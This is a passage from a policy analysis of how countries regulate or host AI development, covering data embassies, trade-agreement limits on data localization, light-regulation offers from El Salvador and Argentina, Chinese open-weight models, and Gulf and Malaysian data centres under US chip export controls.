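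Like a tax haven, a country that hosts a data embassy attracts business by not applying its own rules, but another country's rules apply instead. Estonia has good reason to look after its own registers in Luxembourg. It is less clear who would check a private company's servers in a Saudi hub, because the foreign regulator would be thousands of kilometres away and Saudi inspectors might have no right to enter. If the company were training AI models there, Saudi Arabia would have given up much of the leverage it could otherwise gain from hosting AI data centres.

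### Trade agreements that limit the rules

A country's trade agreements may already forbid it from requiring data localization. Del Giovane and colleagues found that by 2022, 27 trade agreements involving 32 countries banned such requirements. The usual clause forbids governments from requiring companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. In the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, the clause itself contains no exception. The equivalent clause in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, allows exceptions for legitimate public policy goals.

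How much such a promise restricts a country depends largely on its exceptions. The EU and Singapore have had a digital trade agreement in force since 1 February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement including prohibition of data localisation requirements* notes that either side may still require data localization if the rule is necessary for a legitimate public goal, proportionate and non-discriminatory. If the EU objected to a Singaporean rule, Singapore would have to show that the rule met those conditions. Singapore has made similar commitments to Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore and the European Free Trade Association States Sign Digital Economy Agreement*. Some agreements also leave out whole categories of data. The electronic commerce chapter of the trade agreement between Southeast Asian countries,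 Australia and New Zealand mostly does not apply to information that a government holds or that a company processes for it (ASEAN, 2024).

The United States has used tariffs to get such promises. In July 2025 Indonesia agreed to give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data to the United States, as part of a deal that lowered the planned American tariff on its goods from 32 to 19 percent. Indonesia had already relaxed its localization rule for private companies in 2019, so the concession mainly made it harder to tighten the rule again.

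The newest regional agreement is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reported that it is legally binding, covers data flows and AI among other subjects, and enters into force 180 days after signing, which would be in mid-May 2027. Countries that are ready can go ahead with a project, such as freer data flows in one sector, and others can join later.

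DEFA will probably give its members wide discretion to localize data. Before the signing, techUK's *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement* expected a ban only on "unnecessary" localization. The effect of such a ban would depend largely on who decides what is necessary. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a 2020 trade agreement between Southeast Asian countries, China, Japan and others, lets each government decide for itself. If DEFA does the same, a member could keep almost any localization rule by declaring the rule necessary. Indonesia, at least, seems more interested in using the agreement to attract investment, which Kurniawan (2026) reported as an aim of officials in *Indonesia ties ASEAN digital pact to data center, AI strategy*.

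ASEAN's members also have commitments to China. Their upgraded trade agreement with China, which covers the digital economy, was due to enter into force on 1 December 2026, according to *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation* (Pitlo, 2026), a column for China's state news agency. A small country may therefore have to check a new data rule against promises to several larger partners.

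Some see these agreements as a way to make AI rules binding. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argues that global AI summits have produced only voluntary statements, while a regional group could require countries to follow AI rules in order to access its trade. It offers the digital agreement between Singapore and Australia as a template, because that agreement already has binding terms on data flows and treats AI as an area of cooperation.

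The incentive could be strong for countries that depend on trade with their neighbours. But the binding terms in such agreements have mostly stopped governments from regulating, whereas an AI safety clause would have to require them to regulate. Singapore and Australia made binding promises on data flows but agreed only to cooperate on AI, possibly because binding promises to regulate are hard to agree on.

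Existing clauses could even obstruct safety regulation. The Japan Economic Foundation notes that CPTPP-type agreements usually ban mandatory disclosure of source code as well as data localization. A government would need an exception to examine a developer's code before letting it sell a model, or to require copies of its safety records on local servers. Countries negotiating digital agreements now could include such an exception for AI safety with little effect on trade in ordinary software.

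## Countries that offer AI developers lighter rules

Some governments now advertise light regulation as a reason for AI companies to invest. Critics fear, and some free-market writers hope, that these offers will attract AI development the way tax havens attracted corporate profits. El Salvador and Argentina have made two of the most explicit offers.

### The fear and the hope

Nussbaum (2023) predicted in *Offshore* that AI companies would escape regulation much as the rich escape taxes. He imagines a firm that wants to use a text generator with no safeguards to sway an election in a neighbouring country. Its home country forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from an Irish firm, runs it in a rented data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey, leaving each regulator able to see only part of the operation.

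The prediction assumes that software moves across borders as easily as money, that countries will compete for the business, and that powerful models will reach small firms with little to lose. Nussbaum acknowledged that the last assumption did not yet hold in 2023, when the best systems belonged to large companies that feared lawsuits and bad publicity. He cited shipping as support, arguing that if the owners of huge, easily tracked ships can choose their regulator, the owners of software should be able to do so more easily.

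A registered office matters less to AI rules than a flag does to a ship, so the shipping comparison is weaker than it looks. A Californian developer that moved its office to Bermuda would still have to follow EU rules for any model it sold in Europe. The move could exempt it only from rules that depend on where a developer is based.

Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, first published in July 2025, supports "flags of convenience" for AI. It argues that governments, like restaurants, do better when they have competitors, and that licensing would protect established developers from new ones. It suggests that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the US Senate about AI in 2023 to gain this protection. It also notes that the American flag's share of world shipping capacity fell from half in the 1950s to 0.57 percent today, and suggests that a licensing system might drive AI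 away in the same way.

The concern that regulation favors established companies is reasonable, and some people who want more regulation share it. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns of a race to the bottom, but it also notes that large companies can afford lawyers for dozens of legal systems while start-ups often cannot. A permissive country could also help others by showing that a product they had banned was harmless. But the comparison to choosing a restaurant fails for severe risks, because a badly tested model can hurt people whose governments had no say in the rules, whereas a bad meal goes to the person who chose the restaurant.

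Human Progress recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador, mostly for their low taxes and easy company registration. Estonia is in the EU, so a start-up that moved there might save tax but would still have to follow the AI Act and other European safety rules.

### El Salvador's liability shield

El Salvador's Legislative Assembly passed its AI law, the *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías*, in February 2025. The law created a national AI agency and a register of developers. Developers that join the register and follow any technical rules that apply to them get several legal protections.

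| Protection | Main condition |
|---|---|
| No liability for research, experiments or tests in an isolated environment, even if they go wrong | No commercial deployment and no direct interference with users' rights |
| No liability when other people misuse a tool | The developer made reasonable efforts to meet safety and ethical standards |
| No liability for use of exported AI outside El Salvador | The developer followed Salvadoran export law and relevant international agreements |
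| Courts should avoid orders that limit the use of openly available data | The use respects copyright and privacy law |

El Salvador's AI law also requires companies that use AI commercially to tell people when AI made or shaped a decision about them, and to let them appeal to a human. The country's data protection and cybersecurity laws still apply. The AI law contains no tax break, so the zero tax rates that Human Progress praises must come from other legislation.

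The new agency issued detailed rules in August 2025. Under Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025), a company must register if it relies mainly on AI, without real human oversight, for important decisions about people, such as diagnosing patients, approving loans or hiring staff. The rules exempt companies that only supply general-purpose models to others, and systems still in training as long as nobody uses the results to make decisions about individuals.

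The agency may ask registered companies for performance figures and a general description of a system. It cannot demand source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or raw training data, or force a company to let outsiders audit them. If a company breaks the rules, the agency first gives it advice and at least 60 days to fix the problem. The agency refers a case to other authorities only if the violations are serious and repeated, though it can act immediately against a clear and imminent danger.

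Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical San Francisco model, trained it near San Salvador instead of in Malaysia. El Salvador's rules would formally cover Heron because they apply to any system trained on computers in the country, but they would not require registration, a risk assessment or test results before release. Most other countries would not require these either, so El Salvador's exemption offers a frontier developer little that dozens of countries without an AI law do not.

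The liability protections are more unusual, but they bind only Salvadoran courts. If a criminal used Heron to attack a hospital in Texas, the victims could sue in Texas, where a judge would not have to follow Salvadoran law. The protections matter most when victims have to sue in El Salvador, so Salvadorans are the most likely to lose compensation under the law.

The ban on inspecting weights and research could do more damage to safety norms if large developers ever came, because it would conflict with an agreement that asked host countries to check training runs. But the agency's director issued these rules and could presumably change them faster than the legislature could change a law. The agency has already softened one part of the law that might have worried developers of closed models. The law says that models should not be subject to restrictive licences, but the August rules declare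 proprietary licences fully valid and enforceable.

### Argentina's promise not to regulate

In a June 2026 *Financial Times* article, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised AI companies the world's "most attractive" legal and tax framework. ABC Color's *Milei ofrece desregulación y baja fiscalidad para el sector de la IA* (2026) summarised the article. In October he told the US Chamber of Commerce, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence." ABC News' *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026) reported that he has also proposed "nonhuman corporations" run entirely by AI agents.

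The more concrete part of Argentina's offer is financial. The Rio Times' *OpenAI’s $25 Billion Patagonia Bet* describes the country's existing incentive scheme for large investments, RIGI, as offering long-term stability in taxes, customs and foreign exchange. A bill that was awaiting Senate approval in early November would cut the corporate tax rate from 25 to 15 percent for projects of at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries. Because the global minimum tax rate is also 15 percent, foreign governments applying it would usually have no extra tax to collect. The proposed incentives do not require companies to reserve any computing capacity for Argentines or to disclose how much energy and water they use.

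Investment has lagged behind announcements. On 10 October 2025, two weeks before midterm elections, Milei's office celebrated Stargate Argentina, a data centre in Patagonia that would have up to 500 megawatts of capacity and cost up to $25 billion. OpenAI had signed a letter of intent with a local company, Sur Energy, but did not plan to invest, according to Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025). Sur Energy's co-founder said investment funds would pay for the building and OpenAI would buy the computing power. By late May 2026, nobody had submitted the project to RIGI. The government had approved 17 other projects and was considering another 23, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Chau GPT* (2026).

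Visitor logs show that representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle have met Milei or his aides. A Polish energy company, Green Capital, plans a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia but had no customer for it by November. Its head of international development said it chose Patagonia because of disputes over electricity in crowded parts of the United States and Europe. Patagonia has strong winds, cheap gas, a cold climate and few residents who would be disturbed by the noise. It would keep these advantages if Argentina adopted strict rules on model testing, so a data centre there would be poor evidence that light regulation had attracted it.

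A promise not to regulate is also worth less in a country where policy changes often, because developers, like a tax haven's customers, need the terms to last. In Argentina, Milei's successor could pass an AI law, and ABC News describes Milei's tax bill as an attempt to win over companies wary of the country's chronic instability.

### Comply, evade or leave

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, a company chooses whether to comply or evade. If the company evades, the government can tolerate it or enforce its law more aggressively, for instance by applying the law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. The company can then leave the market. A country may therefore end up with no rules, with companies that adapt to its rules, with partial evasion, or without some companies'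 products.

Whether a developer complies with the EU's rules, evades them or leaves Europe depends on what each option costs. Suppose Heron's maker has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, earns $2 billion a year in profit from Europe, and would spend $100 million to comply. The maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover, would be $600 million. If the chance of that fine is one in ten, evasion costs $60 million on average and is cheaper than complying. Complying becomes cheaper once the chance exceeds one in six, which is why doubts about the EU AI Office's staffing matter. Leaving Europe would cost far more than either.

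Suppose the company earns $4 million a year in Kenya, and Kenya writes its own testing rule, which costs $10 million to follow. The company will ignore the rule if Kenya doesn't enforce it and leave if Kenya does. But if Kenya accepted the tests the company had already done for the EU, compliance might cost only $500,000, and staying would be worthwhile. A small country may therefore gain more from copying a large market's rule than from writing a stricter one, but it would lose this advantage if the large market dropped the rule.

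Governments also compete for investment and for influence over the rules. In the academic article *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results: different national rules that coexist, international harmonisation, one large market's rules becoming the global standard, or a split into separate national AI industries. They describe a trade-off in which companies can exploit the gaps if countries keep different rules, but may have to build separate products if each country enforces its own rules abroad. They expect countries to insist on their own rules for things like compute and training data and to cooperate selectively on the rest.

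They also suggest that the United States could be the main low-regulation jurisdiction. They read President Trump's January 2025 order, which scrapped several of the Biden administration's safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move their operations there. An American developer looking for light federal rules had little reason to move to San Salvador. The sudden export ban on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made staying in the United States look riskier, but moving abroad would not have removed that risk quickly.

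### What keeps developers where they are

People who warn that AI developers will relocate tend not to name a frontier developer that has done so. United Nations University says that developers might move to countries with fewer restrictions but gives no example, and Nussbaum's example of a firm with a Bermudan holding company is hypothetical. Lancieri and colleagues' examples are of companies that left a market or withheld products from it. Google left China rather than comply with censorship, and Meta and Apple delayed AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Neither step required moving a head office or a training run. Some smaller AI firms have moved to Singapore, so relocation is possible when a company has enough reason.

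A developer that moved abroad to avoid American rules would probably find access to advanced AI chips the hardest thing to keep, since it would still need them and the US government could refuse to license their export. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on China, argues that the United States and its allies still control the key stages of the supply chain for these chips. It notes that Chinese developers have some of the world's best engineers but depend partly on foreign cloud computing because China cannot make enough good chips. American control would weaken if China, or anyone else outside the American alliance, could make comparable chips in large numbers.

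Companies already look abroad for data centre sites because American and European grids are crowded, and electricity may be the first of their reasons for staying at home to disappear. But a company can use a data centre abroad without relocating there. Sur Energy expected Stargate Argentina to need only about 100 permanent staff, mostly for maintenance. OpenAI's researchers would have stayed where they were, and American law would still have applied to the company.

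Capital can in principle move anywhere, but investors who spend billions on a building want courts and tax terms that will last. Sur Energy's co-founder said the Patagonian project would be impossible without RIGI, Argentina's incentive regime for large investments. A rich country with stable institutions could offer similar security more easily than Argentina can, so the need for it is less of an obstacle for a developer considering the Gulf than for one considering Patagonia.

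Market-access rules like the EU's influence developers mainly because developers want to sell in that market. But a company might one day earn most of its money by using its best models itself, for example to design drugs or trade shares, instead of selling access to them. It could then leave the European market for AI models and lose little revenue. It would have more reason to look for a haven than any developer that now depends on selling its models.

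### Models that spread without anyone moving

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. A Chinese developer can therefore supply an American company without opening an American office or even knowing that the company exists. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP investigated this trade and found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

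Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays three cases. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public found out only because an independent developer recognised it. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one. Over the preceding year, Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading site for open models.

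AI models have no permanent identifier like a ship's IMO number. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing the model's origin.

Some of these models also have weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that the Chinese company Zhipu had released a model with strong hacking abilities and no meaningful safeguards, five months after Anthropic had restricted access to a comparable model. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US standards institute also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Better safeguards at release would help only partly, because users can strip them from this model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according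 to the House report.

In this case, a government cannot act at most of the points where it might otherwise apply a rule. The developer is based in China and has its legal home there. The EU AI Office can order a recall, but it cannot retrieve copies from thousands of private servers. Nussbaum's election firm would no longer need Bermuda, Ireland or Brazil, because it could download a model and run it at home. His expectation that lightly controlled AI would reach small firms has held up better than his account of how it would reach them.

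The House report comes from Republican committee chairmen who want an American alternative to Chinese models, so it is not a neutral survey. They describe the three companies they discuss as illustrations. Much of their concern is about dependence on China and stolen American technology, which are separate issues from whether a model is safe. Using a Chinese model also does not necessarily send data to China. Airbnb, for example, runs its versions on servers in the United States. But CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues that Chinese models can bring political bias and security flaws even if the Chinese government does nothing.

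Governments can still regulate users. The chairmen recommend barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and setting a standard for recording which models a product contains. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also reports these recommendations. A rule-taking country could adopt similar rules for its banks and hospitals, but base them on a model's test results instead of where it was developed. El Salvador would find this harder than most, because its AI law forbids restrictions on open-source AI as long as the use complies with Salvadoran law and international agreements.

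Acting early would help, because companies build other software around the models they adopt. The chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison may overstate the difficulty of switching for now. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, but it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

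## Hosting AI data centres: the Gulf states and Malaysia

El Salvador and Argentina offered AI developers lighter rules and have attracted few of them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia compete mainly with electricity, land and fast permits, and have drawn much larger projects. Officials in a host country can also enter a data centre, inspect it and turn off its power, which they can't do when a company is only registered there. There is no public sign that any of the three has used this authority to check whether an AI model is safe. The rules covering their chips came mostly from the United States and concern who may use the chips.

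### Who hosts, owns and supplies the chips

If Microsoft runs Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi for a bank in Nairobi, the UAE hosts the compute, American companies own and supply it, and a Kenyan company uses it. A country's share of the world's compute therefore depends on whether one counts the chips it hosts, owns, uses or supplies.

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The American share is growing and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, so its average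 chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

| What is counted | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Location: where AI compute has gone since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10%, all others about 18% | October 2026 |
| Ownership: compute held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | End of 2025 |
| Supply: compute from Nvidia chips | Over 60% | 2026 |
| Manufacture: leading AI chips made by TSMC of Taiwan | Almost all | 2026 |

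The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI, and the last two figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The five American companies own chips in many countries, so they must own some of the compute outside the United States and China.

The users of AI chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study, warns against assuming that the host country is the user, because customers can reach many of these machines through cloud services.

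Hosting may spread in the next few years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade, more than Europe will have. It lists announced projects totalling almost 24 gigawatts in six of those countries, including 8.5 gigawatts in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

### The Gulf campuses

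In May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 5 gigawatts would run about 3.6 million of them. Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The finished campus would equal about a fifth of that total, or more if it used newer chips that do more work per watt.

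G42, an Emirati technology company whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser, is building the campus. American companies were to operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them. The first large project on the campus, Stargate UAE, has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, with OpenAI and Oracle as operators. Its partners said in 2025 that they expected to start the first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity, in 2026.

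Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Europe 2031 lists three announced Saudi sites, one of 1.5 gigawatts and two of 1 gigawatt each. Humain also agreed in November 2025 to build a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI. In both countries, a company close to the government owns much of the infrastructure, and American developers are among the main users.

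Announced capacity is a poor guide to how much companies will build. Europe 2031 acknowledges that multi-gigawatt projects face more risk of delay or failure in these countries than in the United States or Europe. The war in Iran added to that risk. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide build-out, but could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

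Companies go to the Gulf largely because they can get electricity there soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre economics in *The Compute Coalition* and found that how soon a site can start running matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least twice the American price for power if it can start a year earlier. The paper ranked the United States and the UAE highest among the countries it compared.

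The host gets investment and a more secure supply of AI services. In *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how middle powers should buy frontier AI, Leicht argues that they can't realistically build it themselves and should negotiate long-term access. He worries that a supplier short of computing power might ration foreign customers' access. Chips on the host's territory reduce that danger, but they help much less if the supplier withdraws the model itself, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026.

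### What the United States asked for in return

The United States extended its chip export controls to the UAE and Saudi Arabia in 2023, as the researcher Lennart Heim recounted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Since then, Gulf buyers have needed American permission for advanced chips, and Washington has attached conditions to it.

In its 2025 agreement with the United States, the UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to stop American technology from reaching others. It also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

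These are security conditions, which govern who may use the chips, where the chips are and who can get near them. A safety condition would govern the models, for example by requiring a developer to test, before continuing training, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical San Francisco model, trained Heron's successor in Abu Dhabi. Security conditions might require the data centre's operator to verify the company's identity, track every chip and protect the model's weights from theft, all of which could be done without testing the model.

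The public description of the Gulf approvals includes no safety condition. The Commerce Department did not publish the full licences, so they could contain an unannounced one, though that would be surprising. Federal law did not require safety tests from developers in the United States either.

Security and safety conditions overlap. A stolen model is dangerous partly because the thief can remove its safeguards, so guarding the weights also helps with safety. Records of who rents chips, how many and for how long would give a regulator most of what it needs to spot a large training run. A government could add safety conditions by building on the security reports that operators already have to make.

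The United States would have the leverage to ask. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that the shortage of AI chips has increased American leverage, since every chip has other willing buyers. So far, Washington has used its influence against strict regulation. In June 2026, 35 governments signed an American-led declaration on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In a text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, apparently the same declaration, the signatories promise to work towards more investment in data centres and wider access to compute.

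### Malaysia and its Chinese customers

Malaysia's data centre boom began partly because Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when they were using so much land and electricity. Singapore began approving a few again in 2022. Meanwhile, developers turned to the Malaysian state of Johor, across the strait, which had cheaper land and spare power and was close enough to serve the same customers. American and Chinese companies both built or rented data centres there.

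American export controls kept the best Nvidia chips out of China, which gave Chinese AI developers a particular reason to use data centres in Malaysia. Heim pointed out that a company could use chips there over the internet, and that the export controls he was discussing did not cover this. Chinese developers could therefore often legally rent chips that they could not legally buy.

Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). American authorities are investigating whether some of its chips went to China illegally. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

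Smuggling seems to be the larger part. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) were smuggled into China through 2025, making up about a third of the country's compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about 1.1 million H100s, which is within Epoch's range but well above its central estimate.

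Some of the chips may have passed through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz treats the gap of about $3 billion as consistent with smuggling (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). The gap is suggestive evidence at best, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. For instance, one country may not count goods that only pass through its ports.

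In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. By July the Trump administration was considering restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July Malaysia announced that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a permit and would have to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

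The permit rule covers only physical chips. A Chinese company that rents servers in Johor uploads its data and downloads the finished model, so it exports no hardware and needs no permit. Malaysia could therefore address the American complaint about smuggling while keeping its Chinese customers.

That compromise may not last. Nanos and colleagues reported in December 2026 that the United States had issued a new interim rule on chip exports and that Congress was considering more, including the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to chips used from abroad. If the bill passed, an operator in Johor might need American permission to rent to a customer in Beijing. The act would still be a security rule, and it would not limit what an American developer could train on the same servers.

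### What a host could require

A host that wanted to regulate training would first have to decide which sites matter, and could start from California's threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that in a long training run. The time needed is then:

time = 10^26 / (number of chips × 0.4 × 10^15)

With 100,000 chips, the run takes about 29 days and draws about 140 megawatts. With 10,000 chips, it takes more than nine months and draws only 14 megawatts. In theory, the finished Abu Dhabi campus could complete it in less than a day. The 35,000 GB300s that the United States approved for each Gulf company have roughly the computing power of 90,000 H100s, enough to complete such a run in about a month.

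A rule for sites above 100 megawatts would therefore cover the sites where a developer could train a frontier model quickly, while leaving out most ordinary data centres. It would miss slower training runs and runs split between smaller sites in several countries. The host country has four main powers over the sites the rule covers.

| Power | Has a government used it? | Was AI safety the reason? |
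|---|---|---|
| License large sites | Yes: Singapore paused approvals, and Johor has rejected applications | No |
| Require reports of large training runs | Yes: the United States, until January 2025 | Partly, but it acted as the developers' home country |
| Admit inspectors | Yes: the UAE and others allow American checks on exported goods | No |
| Cut the power | Yes: Kazakhstan cut off bitcoin miners in 2022 | No |

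Licensing is the most familiar way for a host government to set conditions on data centres. Johor set up a committee in 2024 to vet data centre applications, and within months it had rejected about 30 percent of them, mostly over water and electricity. Such a committee could also ask whether the operator will report large training runs.

The usual objection to a safety review, that investors would go elsewhere, is serious mainly when the review delays construction. Carnegie estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt site $500 million, or about $42 million a month if the loss builds up evenly. Facing that loss, an investor comparing Johor with a site in Thailand might well leave. A review that took place during construction would cost little more than the paperwork.

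By the same estimate, a host that can power sites quickly can ask for more in return. If the UAE can power a site a year sooner than an American utility could, the earlier start is worth over $500 million to the company for every 100 megawatts, and few safety conditions would cost nearly that much. Malaysia has less bargaining power if its neighbours can connect sites just as quickly.

A host country has more leverage over a company once its data centre is built. Before construction, the company can easily choose another country. Afterwards it can't move the building, and moving the chips out of Malaysia would require a permit from the Malaysian government. A host could therefore wait until a site was running before imposing new rules, but later investors would notice, so Gulf governments that want ten more years of investment have good reason not to do this.

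Reporting training runs would be easier for everyone. The operator already knows who is renting chips, how many and for how long, and can use the formula above to roughly estimate the number of operations without anyone looking at the customer's data. Electricity use alone is not enough to identify a training run, because a site training one large model can use about as much power as a site answering millions of users' questions.

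Besides the reporting duty that Trump revoked, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. It did not finish the rule before President Biden left office. Malaysia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have no known comparable duty. One obstacle in the Gulf is that governments would be regulating their own investments. If G42 failed to report a training run, the official responsible for enforcement would have to confront a company whose chairman is one of the most powerful people in the UAE.

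Inspection is harder to adapt to safety. Officials who check exported chips need to count them and confirm who is using them. A safety inspector would need access to the model, or at least to the developer's test results, and the expertise to understand both. Few governments have staff who can do this. Security conditions can also obstruct inspections, since they exist partly to keep people away from the model's weights. If an Emirati official asked to examine an American model, US officials might suspect an attempt to obtain the technology. That suspicion could sometimes be justified, because a government could use a safety inspection to copy valuable technology. Saudi Arabia's draft law on data embassies could also leave Saudi inspectors with no right to enter some private sites.

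A host could avoid most of these problems by asking developers for evidence of testing instead of access to their models. Before a developer rents another 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, for example, the host might require it to show that a competent body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, has tested its latest model.

Cutting the power is the strongest but least precise measure. In January 2022, during an electricity shortage, Kazakhstan's grid operator disconnected bitcoin miners, including legally registered ones. Many had arrived from China only months earlier, after China banned mining, and some then moved to other countries. AI developers would find it harder to leave as quickly because their chips need export licences and much more complex buildings. But disconnecting a site would also cut off every other customer using it, perhaps including hospitals and banks.

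Cutting the power might not stop the training for long, either. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a company that lost power in Johor could resume from the last copy on chips elsewhere, losing a few hours or days of work. The measure would work best when other large sites were full or their governments had agreed to refuse the same customer.

### The San Francisco Declaration

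Hosts and chip suppliers took a step towards joint rules on 15 November 2026, when the United States and its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The US State Department names ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. This list appears in its press release, quoted in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), and in a photograph caption in Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Neither Saudi Arabia nor Malaysia is on the list. Early reports described nine governments. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) repeated that count from the *Financial Times*, and the list relayed by InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали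 угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) leaves out Singapore.

The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Signatories agree to protect critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks and communications systems, and sensitive technology whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. They also call for stronger enforcement of their national policies on both.

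The terms in the State Department's account include no duty to test models or report on training. The declaration covers the risk that enemies might steal or disrupt AI, but not the harm a model might do when its rightful owner uses it. It proposes five working groups, including one on "security and resilience" that could in principle take up shared rules for data centre sites, but another will work on "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

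The practical effect is uncertain even for security. Singapore's digital ministry described the 2025 founding declaration as non-binding (MDDI, 2025). The founding declaration, in a copy published by the Lithuanian government, already mentioned cooperation on protecting technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control", so the November declaration mainly adds working groups and a common way to identify what needs protection. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the November declaration leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments. Critics cited in Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* have called the wider initiative unfocused and centred on the United States, though Bean thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind.

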